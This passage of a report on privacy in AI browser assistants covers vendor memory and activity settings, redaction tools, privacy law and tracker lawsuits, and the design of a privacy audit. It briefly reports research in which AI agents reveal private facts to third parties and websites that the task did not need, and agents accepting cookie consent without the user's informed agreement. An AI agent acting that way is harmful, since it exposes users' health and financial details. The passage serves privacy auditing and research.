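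The researchers deliberately chose conditions that favoured leaks. They used the accounts that had received pasted text, left all memory on, and wrote prompts meant to draw the facts out. The result shows that an assistant with memory and an email account can send private facts to a third party, but the test did not measure how often this would happen with an ordinary request to "reply to Anna".

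### What the settings stop

Private or temporary chats are the simplest control. Google recommends Gemini's temporary chats for anything a user does not want Gemini to remember. It does not train its models on these chats, but it keeps them with the user's account for 72 hours. The tracker studies found no chat content going to third parties from private chats on chatbot websites, though nobody has repeated that test on browser side panels.

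Google's main switch, Keep Activity, is on by default for adults, Google says. While it is on, Google saves chats and information from websites visited with Gemini in Chrome, normally for 18 months, and can use them to train models. Turning it off stops the training and keeps future chats out of the activity log. Google still holds those chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may read some of them for safety reasons.

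There are two exceptions. If a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for three years. If a reviewer has already read a chat, deleting it from the log does not delete the reviewer's copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. Google disconnects these copies from the user's account, but a chat about a medical letter may well contain the patient's name.

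When someone asks Gemini in Chrome about a page, Google also logs the page's content to their account "temporarily", but does not show it in the activity log. A user who checks the log can see that they asked about a bank statement, but not how much of the statement Google received.

Keep Activity is on by default, and users have a reason to leave it on because some features depend on it. Gemini Agent can use a remote browser only when the setting is on, and the connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, stops working when it is off. Someone who wants the agent to book a train therefore has to accept the saved history as well.

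OpenAI divides its controls differently. Its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists turning off memory, deleting saved memories, disconnecting a Google app and deleting chats as separate steps. If ChatGPT has read a hospital letter in someone's Gmail, disconnecting Gmail prevents further reading, but any chat about the letter remains, and so does any memory ChatGPT made from it. For former users of the Atlas browser, deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete Atlas's browser memories. OpenAI directs requests about those to its privacy portal or support staff.

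When memory is on, ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with an app the user has connected, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Many people would probably like to let ChatGPT use its memories without sharing them with other companies. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 conclusions that a research tool had drawn from their own chats. They were more curious than distressed, and were generally comfortable with the chatbot's maker using such conclusions, but much less comfortable with advertisers and third-party apps doing so.

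Some of the 18 participants were happy for accurate conclusions about them to exist but wanted to restrict who could use those conclusions, which a delete button does not allow. Others wanted to correct or remove conclusions they found misleading. That is difficult on a memory page that lists facts but not what a model could infer from them. The participants were all regular users, and people who dislike ChatGPT's data practices were unlikely to take part, so the sample does not represent the public.

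Per-site blocking takes effect before the assistant reads the page. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app asks before using a new website and keeps lists of allowed and blocked ones, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users can choose a more permissive setting that asks less often. Atlas had a similar switch in its address bar, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said that ChatGPT could not view a blocked page or create memories from it. According to OpenAI's help pages, the switch did not change chat history or training settings, so blocking a clinic's website did not remove a summary from an earlier chat.

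The equivalent for agents is a confirmation request. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that ChatGPT asks before sharing personal information with a website and explains what it will send, where and why. This should help when an agent is about to type a phone number into a form, but is less likely to help when an agent reveals something through its choice of link, as in the *AgentTell* experiment.

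Training opt-outs do the least for privacy in the ordinary sense. They stop a company from training its models on chats, but the company still receives the page, stores the chat and can personalise answers. Google's activity settings, which include its opt-out, also do not control whether it anonymises chats and uses them to improve its services.

### Logs of what an agent did

Chrome's ordinary history does not make clear whether the user or Gemini opened a page, but Google has been testing ways to show this. In August, *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (Cubbins, 2026) reported a test version with a Gemini tab that logs actions such as downloading files and filling in passwords. In November, test versions of Chrome gained a "Who browsed" filter that separates the user's visits from Gemini's, according to *Google Chrome is working on 3 new filters* (Oberoi, 2026). The filter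 did not appear when Oberoi switched on the relevant settings, and Google had not announced a release.

A log like this would help anyone who lets an agent work unattended. They could see from it that Gemini had visited a pharmacy's website or used a saved password. But neither report describes the entries a privacy audit needs most, which are what Gemini typed into the pharmacy's forms and what page content went to Google.

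### Removing private details before sending

Most of these settings limit what a vendor does with a page after receiving it. A more protective design keeps some or all of the page on the user's computer.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on that removes private details from web pages before a web agent can see them. When the agent requests a page, a small language model on the user's own computer searches the text, form fields and labels for 13 kinds of personal information. PrivWeb then deletes what it finds from the DOM, or redraws the page without it if the agent requests a screenshot. For financial details, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. It marks the other kinds without interrupting, and blocks them unless the user allows them.

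In a test on 107 recorded sessions containing 2,189 private items, PrivWeb detected private items with 75.4 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 100 per cent for addresses and health information, but only 72.5 per cent for identity numbers and 71.1 per cent for online identities, two of the categories it ranks as most sensitive. If accuracy here means the share of items found, and each item is equally hard to find, PrivWeb would have about a 32 per cent chance of finding all four private items on a page that had four (0.754⁴). It also cannot detect private items in canvases, which are areas of a page that code draws as an image, or in embedded PDFs, a common format for bank statements.

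It is also slow. Checking a page took 6.42 seconds on average, and the recorded tasks averaged 19 steps, so a check at every step would add about two minutes to an average task.

Fourteen people tried PrivWeb and two stripped-down versions, and 13 preferred the full one. They felt better protected, and the extra choices did not noticeably increase their mental effort. A version that announced each use of private data but offered no way to stop it made people more frustrated. The study measured how protected people felt, not how much data got past PrivWeb. Users could hide anything PrivWeb had missed by clicking on it, but they seldom did, partly because they assumed the agent needed the information.

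Sometimes the agent needs the data that a filter hides. If the filter hides an address, the agent can't order a parcel, so the user has to allow the address or finish the order by hand. PrivWeb is still a research prototype. Chromium's page reader, described earlier, is part of a shipping product, but it redacts much less, leaving out hidden passwords and some payment fields.

### Running the model on the user's computer

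If a local model can find private details, it can also write the summary, so the page never has to leave the computer. But the summary will be worse and take longer. Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the difference, although they tested how well models detect private details, not how well they summarise. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs on a server, scored 82.1 per cent, against 75.4 for the local model. A local model half the size took only 4.05 seconds per page but scored 58.9 per cent. Newer small models are probably better, but an old laptop will still struggle to run them.

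Browsers have so far done some of the assistant's work locally. Atlas could summarise pages for its memories on the device if the user had a recent Mac. Firefox's Smart Window stores its memories locally but creates them on a server.

Local processing is easy to check. An auditor can put a rare phrase in a page, request a summary and search the outgoing traffic for the phrase, or disconnect the computer and see whether the feature still works. The published traffic studies covered extensions and chatbot websites, so they did not test the claims about Atlas or Firefox.

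### Processing in sealed server hardware

Confidential computing is meant to give a large model on a server some of the privacy of a local one. The server's processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that the server's operator cannot read. Before sending a page, the browser requests an attestation from the processor, which is a signed statement identifying the software running in that area. The browser sends the page only if the software matches a version that outsiders have been able to inspect.

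The user still has to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections. Attestation also proves only which software is running. If the approved software logs every page, the hardware won't prevent it, so someone independent has to read the code and check each update.

Apple announced a system like this, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and released its server software for researchers to inspect. The companies behind the main browser assistants make weaker promises. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats. Firefox hides the user's IP address from the model provider, but not the text.

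### Blocking sensitive sites

A browser can also automatically block its assistant from reading certain kinds of page, such as banking and medical sites. Microsoft says Edge does this for its Journeys summaries, though a user can still ask Copilot about a blood test.

Lists of sensitive sites are bound to miss some sensitive information. A hospital's website is easy to classify, but people also discuss illnesses on Reddit and receive test results in Gmail. The filters in Atlas, for example, let a real doctor's name into its memories. Blocking more broadly would also stop the assistant from helping with pages people want explained, such as a confusing medical letter. The block also has to happen before the page is sent, because an assistant that declines to discuss a bank statement may already have uploaded it.

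The outside evidence is better for two less ambitious designs, because researchers tested them in the 2025 extension audit rather than relying on the vendors' descriptions. Perplexity's extension fetched pages from a server that was not logged in as the user, and Wiseone's asked for consent on each site.

Some browser makers prefer to leave the assistant out. Alex Kontos, who develops the Firefox-based browser Waterfox, argues in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs* (Kontos, 2026) that sending browsing data to a language model is an inherent privacy risk, and that even a local model can carry one. The second claim seems too strong for a model that cannot reach the internet. Leaving the assistant out removes the built-in way for page content to reach the vendor, but users also lose the assistant's summaries and answers. Waterfox users can still expose private data by copying text, such as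 a medical letter, into a chatbot's website.

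## Which laws and platform rules apply

The laws and platform rules that apply to a browser assistant depend on what the vendor does with a page and where the user lives. When a patient in Madrid asks an extension to summarise a test result, one European rule covers reading the page from the patient's computer, and another covers what the vendor does with the text. A patient in Ohio has fewer general protections and relies more on the vendor's promises and the extension store's rules.

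### Reading from the user's device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie law, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a person's device, even if the information is not personal. Consent is not needed for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The UK has a similar rule. EDRi's *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance* points out that commercial surveillance often starts with access to a device, so the question of whether that access is allowed comes before any question about personal data.

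This exemption probably covers reading the page when a user clicks "summarise this page", because the click is an explicit request and a remote model needs the text to summarise it. The exemption is much harder to apply to the page addresses that Harpa and MaxAI sent to Mixpanel, because a summary does not need them. Automatic answers to Google searches are a borderline case. Sider's users may have installed it for that feature, but they did not ask for help with each search.

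The directive may also cover an assistant's memory. *Memory as cookies?*, in *Internet Policy Review*, argues that memory on a phone or computer works like a cookie, since software stores information on the device and later retrieves it to recognise the user. If so, Firefox needs either the user's consent or a clear request for the feature to keep its local file of memories. This rule would largely not apply to a profile on a vendor's server, though the GDPR still would. That is a somewhat odd result, since local storage often exposes less data.

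Local models raise a similar problem. According to That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, Chrome downloads a 4 GB AI model without consent, then downloads it again if the user deletes it. Google could address this objection by asking for consent first, and users would still benefit from a model that can process pages without sending them off their computer.

The best evidence of a conflict with the consent rule comes from chatbot websites. Cornelißen reports that Oliveira and colleagues found five that sent the web addresses of conversations to trackers, three of them without cookie consent. Routing the data through a server may not exempt the companies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers that the rule still applies when a script in the browser sends the data to a server-side interface.

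Oliveira and colleagues analysed these practices under EU law but did not decide whether any company had broken it. They reported their findings to EU and UK regulators in April 2026. In May, Spain's data protection authority cited the work and asked the European board to discuss it at a June meeting. Their manuscript does not record the outcome.

### What a vendor may do with the page

The GDPR applies to any vendor that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the vendor is based, and the UK has its own version. The vendor is normally the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. It needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract that it cannot perform without the data. A model provider that only follows the vendor's instructions is a "processor". If the provider also trains its own models on the pages, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs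 its own legal basis.

A vendor's contract with the user can justify sending a page to produce a summary the user asked for, but it is a weaker justification for building a profile. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the data use must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and doubted that personalised content on Facebook passed that test. The court also held that Meta could not rely on its commercial interests to show personalised adverts without consent. An assistant's memory is easier to defend than a social media feed, because remembering may be part of the service the user wants. However, a vendor would struggle to argue that memory is indispensable if the assistant works well without it.

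The GDPR also limits collection to what is necessary for the stated purpose. Merlin's collection of a Social Security number from a tax form is hard to defend under this rule. Sending a whole medical history to answer a question about one doctor is less clear-cut.

Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects has extra protection, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it. The 2023 judgment makes this difficult for assistants that copy whole pages, because if a company collects a mixed set of data together and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. That rule would probably cover an entire email thread about both lunch and chemotherapy. A click on a general "summarise" button is weak evidence of explicit consent, but a request like Wiseone's could meet the standard if it named health data.

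The same protection could apply to conversation titles. Oliveira and colleagues used health-related prompts in their tests, according to Rijo, so a title that reached a tracker could be health data.

Web pages also contain information about other people. Private use of an assistant generally falls outside the GDPR, but a recruiter who summarises job applications with one has to comply with it. National Law Review's *Under the GDPR, Is an Organization Required to Distribute Its Privacy Notice* explains that a company does not always have to send a privacy notice to everyone named in a prompt. It must give the notice when it collects data directly from the person, but normally has up to a month if it got the data elsewhere, with some exceptions.

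### Profiles, access and deletion

Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, such as their interests, health or finances. Labelling a user "probably buying a first home" counts as profiling even if the label is wrong. Users can ask to see, correct or delete such data, and they have an absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing. Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These rules could cover a bank's automatic refusal of a loan based on the profile, but would rarely cover a hotel suggestion.

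The right of access could reveal data sharing that traffic studies miss. *Tracking Conversations* found that Microsoft's Clarity received conversation text from three chatbots whose privacy policies did not mention it. That omission can be lawful, because a privacy notice may list only categories of recipients. But the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, that a person who asks is generally entitled to know the actual recipients. Such a request should cover transfers between companies' servers, although the user still depends on the company to answer honestly.

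The deletion failures that Jarin and colleagues found are also weaker evidence of a legal breach than they appear, because the researchers waited only 48 hours. The GDPR requires deletion "without undue delay" and normally gives a company a month to report what it has done. A fact still retained after two months would be stronger evidence of a breach.

### When an agent clicks "accept"

The GDPR requires consent to be informed and to express the person's own wishes. Some agents accept cookie banners while the user is doing something else. Authorising an agent to buy shoes is hardly an informed decision about the shop's advertising partners. The shop sees only a click, so it may wrongly believe it has valid consent.

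In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office took the view that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy. On that view, a vendor cannot blame its software, but this does not settle how the vendor and the shop should divide responsibility when an agent accepts optional cookies without the user's agreement. An agent that rejects optional cookies, or asks the user, avoids most of the problem.

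Lawmakers have been revising the consent rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving much of the cookie rule into the GDPR, with more exemptions and automatic privacy signals from browsers. In the UK, Deloitte's *2024 advertising tracking round up* described a bill that would extend liability to companies that "instigate" tracking, such as a website owner that adds someone else's tracker. The bill, which became law in 2025, also raised the maximum fine for breaking the cookie rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

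### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading privacy claims. Its closest precedent for browser assistants is a 2024 case against the antivirus company Avast. The FTC alleged that Avast promised to protect people from tracking but collected their browsing histories through its extensions and antivirus software, then sold the data to more than 100 companies through its subsidiary Jumpshot.

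Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling or licensing browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from that data. A similar order against an AI company could require it to delete a model trained on wrongly collected pages. But Avast settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's arguments. The extension audit by Vekaria and colleagues also found no sale of browsing histories. The case is most relevant when a vendor's traffic contradicts its promises.

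California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data, including inferences that a large business uses to build a profile. They can also opt out of the sale of their data and of "sharing" it for advertising across different companies' services. OpenAI is probably sharing data in this sense when it sends hashed email addresses to social networks for targeted advertising. The opt-out would not generally stop Google from using Gemini data internally.

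From 1 January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that automatically sends an opt-out signal to websites. A user who visits a clinic's website with the setting on opts out of having data about the visit sold or shared, but the signal does not stop the browser's own assistant from reading the page.

### The lawsuits over embedded trackers

Individuals can sue under California's Consumer Privacy Act only over certain data breaches, so lawyers often turn to older wiretapping laws, which offer fixed damages without proof of financial loss. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, prohibits reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, or helping someone else to do so, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Federal law is more lenient, since one party's consent is usually enough, and a chatbot company can argue that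 it is a party to the chat.

Three proposed class actions apply these or related privacy laws to trackers on AI websites.

| Case | Federal court | Filed | Allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. Perplexity | Northern District of California | 31 March 2026 | Trackers gave Meta and Google access to users' conversations | Complaint filed |
| Lim v. OpenAI | Northern District of California | 5 May 2026 | Trackers sent queries and identifying data to Meta and Google | Complaint filed |
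| Couture v. OpenAI | Southern District of California | 13 May 2026 | Trackers sent conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers to Meta and Google | OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in August 2026 |

The Perplexity complaint alleges that trackers load as soon as users log in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes Lim's case as one of the first of its kind in federal court. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports that Amargo Couture used ChatGPT to research health and financial matters. The claims in that case rely on wiretapping laws and California's constitutional right to privacy, according to Bateman's *CIPA Litigation Prevention Guide* (2026).

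Independent tests support part of these complaints. Researchers in Madrid saw ChatGPT send conversation titles and addresses to Google Analytics, but did not see it send any data to Meta. Their location, account types or timing may explain the difference. Perplexity sent conversation addresses to Meta until April.

OpenAI's main defence is consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that Couture accepted terms and a privacy policy that disclosed the sharing. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI added a passage about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, four days before it filed that argument. Any consent Couture gave before then has to rest on the older wording.

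Courts have differed on what counts as a user's agreement. In a privacy case about Grok, a judge found that the sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). That ruling concerned where the case should be heard, but the same lack of clear notice could undermine a consent defence. Meta, by contrast, defeated a claim about voice data because the plaintiff had agreed to its data use when he opened an account (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*).

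A clearer warning would help both users and companies. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, Jorge García Herrero, a lawyer who worked on the Madrid study, says a warning about advertisers deserves as much prominence as the familiar notice that AI can make mistakes.

Plaintiffs also have to show what data left the service. A judge dismissed a case about Gemini's access to emails, chats and video calls, partly because the users gave too little detail about what Google had accessed, but allowed them to try again (Law360, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). A case over Meta's tracker on the website of California's motor vehicle department failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received personal or embarrassing information (Law360, *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*). Intercepted traffic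 containing a user's medical question would be much stronger evidence.

A good individual claim may still fail as a class action. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* describes a judge allowing four groups of users to sue together over trackers on healthcare websites. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that users in a long-running case about Chrome's data collection failed to get that permission. They continued with individual claims, most of which survived Google's request to dismiss them. Chatbot users could also find it difficult to sue as a class, because leaks varied with account type and cookie choices.

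The lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, filed in November, concerns data allegedly sent to Perplexity itself. OpenAI is a party to a ChatGPT conversation, but Perplexity is not obviously a party to the communication when someone uses Comet to visit a clinic's website. A wiretapping argument could therefore apply better to a browser that reports page addresses than to a chatbot, although a company would probably reply that users consented or that an address is not the content of a message.

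### Health and student records

Vekaria and colleagues state that collecting health records without proper consent was a "clear violation" of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and that collecting student records violated FERPA, its counterpart for education. The evidence does not fully support these conclusions, because whether either law applies depends on who holds the data as well as how sensitive it is.

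HIPAA binds insurers, most healthcare providers, organisations that process health claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. In the audit, the researchers opened their own records and asked an extension they had installed to summarise them. The vendor of such an extension works for the patient, not the clinic, so HIPAA probably does not apply to it. The government guidance that the paper cites concerns trackers used by healthcare organisations and their contractors, not extensions that patients install themselves.

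FERPA applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It limits when they can disclose student records without consent, but does not stop students from sharing their own grades. A student who opens the course platform Canvas and asks Harpa about an exam result has chosen to share it, even if they do not realise how much of the page Harpa will copy.

The answer could change if the institution or its staff used the assistant. If a hospital hired a vendor to summarise patient records, HIPAA would normally bind the vendor as a contractor. A doctor who used a personal extension on a patient's file could put the hospital in breach, because the hospital would have no suitable agreement with the vendor. A lecturer who used an assistant to summarise a class's grades could cause an unlawful disclosure under FERPA, unless the university had approved the vendor and kept control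 over how it used the data.

Other laws may still protect the patient who chose the extension. The FTC can act against deceptive claims about health data, and Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers many companies outside HIPAA. Under that act, a company must get consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide a product or service the person requested. How much of a page an assistant collects could therefore matter more under the Washington act than under HIPAA.

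### Chrome's store rules and Harpa's promise

Google's Chrome Web Store applies its rules to extensions wherever their users live. Developers must publish a privacy policy and declare what data they collect, such as personal information, web history and website content. The "limited use" rules let them use and transfer data only for the extension's stated purpose, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as security and legal duties. The rules also forbid personalised advertising. Developers may collect browsing activity only for a feature they describe prominently to users.

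Under these rules, an assistant can send a page to a model provider to have it summarised if the developer discloses this. Sending page addresses to Mixpanel might be allowed if the developer uses them only to improve the extension, but selling them to an advertiser would not be.

Five extensions in the 2025 audit had declarations that were hard to reconcile with either their traffic or their other statements.

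| Extension | What its developer declared | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harpa | Personal information, user activity, web history and website content | Whole pages, including health records and private messages |
| Merlin | Personal information and location | Page contents, Google results and form entries |
| MaxAI | Personal information and user activity | Page addresses sent to Mixpanel |
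| Copilot: AI Assistant | Personal information | Page contents and past chats |
| Perplexity | No data | Page addresses, queries and time zones |

Harpa's store page promises not to "collect or sell userdata". Its declaration, the most complete of the five, contradicts the promise not to collect data, and so does the intercepted traffic. Few users would take "collect" to mean keeping data permanently, so someone who relied on the promise could reasonably have opened a medical record. The developer might argue for that narrower meaning, and the traffic cannot show whether Harpa kept the pages.

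The traffic cannot show whether Harpa kept its promise not to sell data. Mixpanel received page addresses, but companies normally pay analytics services, so this was probably not a sale in the ordinary sense. The FTC would therefore have better evidence for a case about the word "collect" than for one about the word "sell", but it would still have to show that the promise was likely to mislead users about something important to them.

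Perplexity's label declared that its extension collected nothing. This was also wrong on a plain reading, although the extension was among the most private in the audit. Harpa declared that it collected a lot, so a user who compared only the labels would correctly conclude that Perplexity collected less than Harpa. The same user would wrongly conclude that Harpa read web pages and Merlin did not.

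Google can remove an extension that breaks its rules but relies heavily on developers to describe their own products accurately. The store rules also do not cover Gemini in Chrome, a competitor to these extensions, because Google builds it into the browser.

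## How to design a full audit

Each published study covers part of the route data takes. Vekaria and colleagues measured what extensions sent and how their answers changed, Jarin and colleagues measured what chatbots remembered, and Ukani and colleagues measured what agents gave to websites. These studies tested different products at different times, so their results cannot be combined into an account of any one assistant. A full audit would follow the same planted facts through a single product, from the web page to the deletion request.

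### What to measure at each stage

The first table lists ten stages, with a question and a metric for each. "Planted" values and facts are ones the auditor has put in a test page or account.

| Stage | Question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | What leaves the browser? | Unneeded planted values sent ÷ unneeded planted values on the page |
| Recipients | Which companies receive it? | Sessions in which a company received a planted value ÷ all sessions |
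| Linkage to identity | Can a recipient tie it to a person? | Sessions in which the company could also connect the value to an email address or account ÷ sessions in which it received the value |
| Storage | Does the assistant keep facts beyond the conversation? | Planted facts recovered later by any method ÷ facts planted |
| Inference | Does it draw conclusions that nobody stated? | Share of accounts given hints that show the trait − share of accounts without hints that show it |
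| Effect on answers | Do stored facts change what it says? | Share of told accounts whose answer has a given feature − the same share for never-told accounts |
| Disclosure by agents | Do websites receive facts the task did not need? | Runs in which the site received an unneeded fact ÷ runs in which the agent had the fact |
| Visibility | Can users see what the assistant has stored? | Recovered facts listed on the memory page ÷ all recovered facts |
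| Deletion | Do deleted facts come back? | Deleted facts recovered after the vendor's deadline ÷ facts deleted |
| Match with policy | Does the vendor keep its promises? | Testable promises that the results contradict ÷ testable promises |

The next table gives the instrument and the comparison for each stage, and the limits of a negative result.

| Stage | Instrument | Comparison | What a negative result cannot show |
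|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Intercepted traffic | The same page without the assistant | That nothing leaves under another trigger or in an unreadable form |
| Recipients | Intercepted traffic and lists of domain owners | The same session without the assistant | That the vendor's server passes nothing on |
| Linkage to identity | Search for emails, hashes and shared cookies | A second account | That the company cannot match people by IP address |
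| Storage | Questions in a new chat on another computer | Never-told accounts | That the server holds no unused copy |
| Inference | Open questions and access requests | Accounts that visited neutral pages | That the vendor has drawn no conclusion it keeps out of answers |
| Effect on answers | Blind scoring | Never-told accounts | That there is no effect too small for the sample |
| Disclosure by agents | Logs from the auditor's own test site | An agent that never had the fact | That the agent would protect the fact on other sites |
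| Visibility | The memory page | Facts recovered by questions | That the page is complete, since questions miss facts too |
| Deletion | The same questions after the deadline | Never-told accounts, and told accounts that deleted nothing | That backups are gone |
| Match with policy | Dated copies of policies, labels and settings | Results from the other stages | That promises about servers are true |

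The auditor should set the formula for each result before collecting data, because the choice of denominator can change a result considerably. In their study of voice assistants, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that Google assigned the expected label to 48 per cent of test accounts trained by voice and 63 per cent of those trained through web searches. The voice average leaves out two labels that Google never assigned after voice queries, but the web average includes them. If both averages include all seven labels, the voice figure falls to 34 per cent and the gap between voice and web roughly doubles.

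### Choosing what to test

An assistant may behave differently for a free user in Ohio than for a paying user in Ireland. This table lists a small set of conditions for one product.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Product form | Extension, built-in sidebar, vendor's website |
| Account state | Signed out, free, paid |
| Settings | Default, memory off, all privacy options on |
| Page type | Public article, page behind a login, half-filled form, search results |
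| Trigger | None, panel opened, question asked, old chat reopened |
| Region | United States, European Union |

Even this set has 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 864 combinations. Running each one 20 times, at five minutes per run, would take 1,440 hours.

An audit that leaves out a condition can miss profiling. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that general questions to Alexa about subjects such as fashion never produced an interest label, while commands such as adding a product to a shopping list always produced the correct one. An auditor who had only asked questions would have concluded that Alexa did not profile its users.

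A pairwise design solves most of this problem. The auditor picks a small set of combinations in which every pair of values from two different conditions appears at least once. Four page types and four triggers make 16 pairs, so the set needs at least 16 combinations. Some pairs are impossible (a signed-out user may have no old chats to reopen), and working around them might bring the total to about 20. Running each combination three times would take five hours.

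Such a screen can catch a leak that depends on two conditions, such as a free account and a reopened chat, but may miss one that depends on three. The auditor should therefore also test the combinations that matter most to users, especially default settings on a page behind a login. When a leak appears, the auditor can find the cause by changing one condition at a time.

Three runs are often enough to find a data flow that the software produces every time. Measuring a change in answers takes far more runs, so auditors should use most of the remaining runs for that, under the default settings.

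The screen can also suggest differences it is too small to confirm. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, 24 per cent of requests from accounts registered with a Gmail address went to trackers, compared with 19 per cent from accounts using another email provider. The researchers ran only one session per configuration and said that confirming the difference would take a separate study.

### Clean accounts and canaries

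A new account may already have a profile. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues opened 200 Google accounts and left them unused for a week. Google labelled 195 of them as homeowners without children and 194 as having a moderately high income. If the researchers had then asked questions as a homeowner, they could have mistaken the existing label for a result of those questions.

To keep the accounts separate, the researchers gave each one its own phone number and created it in a private browser window. They reset the phone or speaker before signing in to a new account, and connected every device through the same IP address. They also excluded accounts that already had the label under test. An audit of browser assistants can take the same steps, using a new browser profile for each account.

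The auditor then needs canaries, the rare invented values introduced earlier. Each page and each field should have its own. A mock clinic page might contain these five:

| Place on the page | Canary |
|---|---|
| Visible paragraph | A doctor named Venstrake |
| Paragraph further down | A treatment called tolvane rinse |
| Page title | The Pellwick Clinic |
| Page address | The word "quenby-visit" |
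| Form field, filled in but not submitted | A street named Harrowmead Steps |

Putting a different canary (a made-up, searchable string) in each part of a test page shows which part leaked, while a single shared canary would show only that something had. If "Pellwick", the canary in the page title, turns up in a tracker's traffic, the tracker received the title. If "Harrowmead Steps", the canary typed into a form, turns up, some software read the form before the user submitted it. Giving each account different canaries also shows whether one account's data has reached another.

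Canaries should look ordinary, because a filter may remove a random string of letters but leave a real address in place. They should also differ from anything an assistant might make up. In the tests by Ukani and colleagues, agents that kept the user's details private often typed a placeholder such as "test@example.com". If the auditor had used that address as the canary, a harmless placeholder would have looked like a leak.

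The control accounts are never given the facts about the user. They visit pages that have the same layout but omit those facts, then receive the same questions on the same days as the other accounts.

Auditors also have to delay some tests. Ukani and colleagues repeated one check an hour later because Google's Project Mariner took time to save its browsing data. Google's labels took an average of 18 days to appear after voice queries and about two days after web searches, while Alexa's took about eight days. A reasonable schedule would test after an hour, a day, a week and four weeks.

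An audit needs separate accounts for each delay it tests, because asking the assistant a question can add information to the profile. If an auditor asks on Monday whether the user likes sailing, that question may still be in the assistant's memory a week later.

### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose an assistant recalls a fact in all three runs on accounts where it was told the fact and in none of the three runs on accounts where it wasn't. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, or p-value, of a split at least this uneven if telling the assistant made no difference. Three recalls can be distributed among six runs in 20 ways. Two of these put all three recalls in the same group, so the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10.

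Researchers usually ask for a p-value below 0.05. With three runs per arm, even a perfect result cannot meet that standard. With four, a perfect result gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03, but a single exception raises it above 0.05.

Larger samples can detect differences that don't show up in every run. With 20 runs per arm, 16 positive answers in one arm and eight in the other give a p-value of about 0.02. If the true rates were 80 and 40 per cent, the auditor would need just under 30 runs per arm for an 80 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05.

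The strength of the evidence from a zero result also depends on the number of runs. If a leak never appears in 20 independent runs, it could still occur in up to 14 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes about 60 runs.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but 20 questions asked through one account are not. For tests of memory and personalisation, the auditor should therefore use the number of accounts as the sample size.

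The auditor should also analyse the traffic from every run. In their prompting experiments, Vekaria and colleagues analysed the traffic only from a run that gave the majority answer, so they could have missed a tracker that an extension contacted in just one of three runs.

Testing many things at once creates false positives. An audit that tested ten assistants on five attributes, with three arms each compared with a control, would make 150 comparisons. Even if none of the assistants profiled anyone, a 5 per cent error rate would produce seven or eight false positives on average.

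Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple tests. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, the auditor compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With five attributes, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01, so a difference of 16 against eight in 20 runs would no longer be statistically significant.

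A canary usually needs no such correction. The auditor has to work out how the invented value travelled, not whether it appeared by chance.

### When the traffic is unreadable

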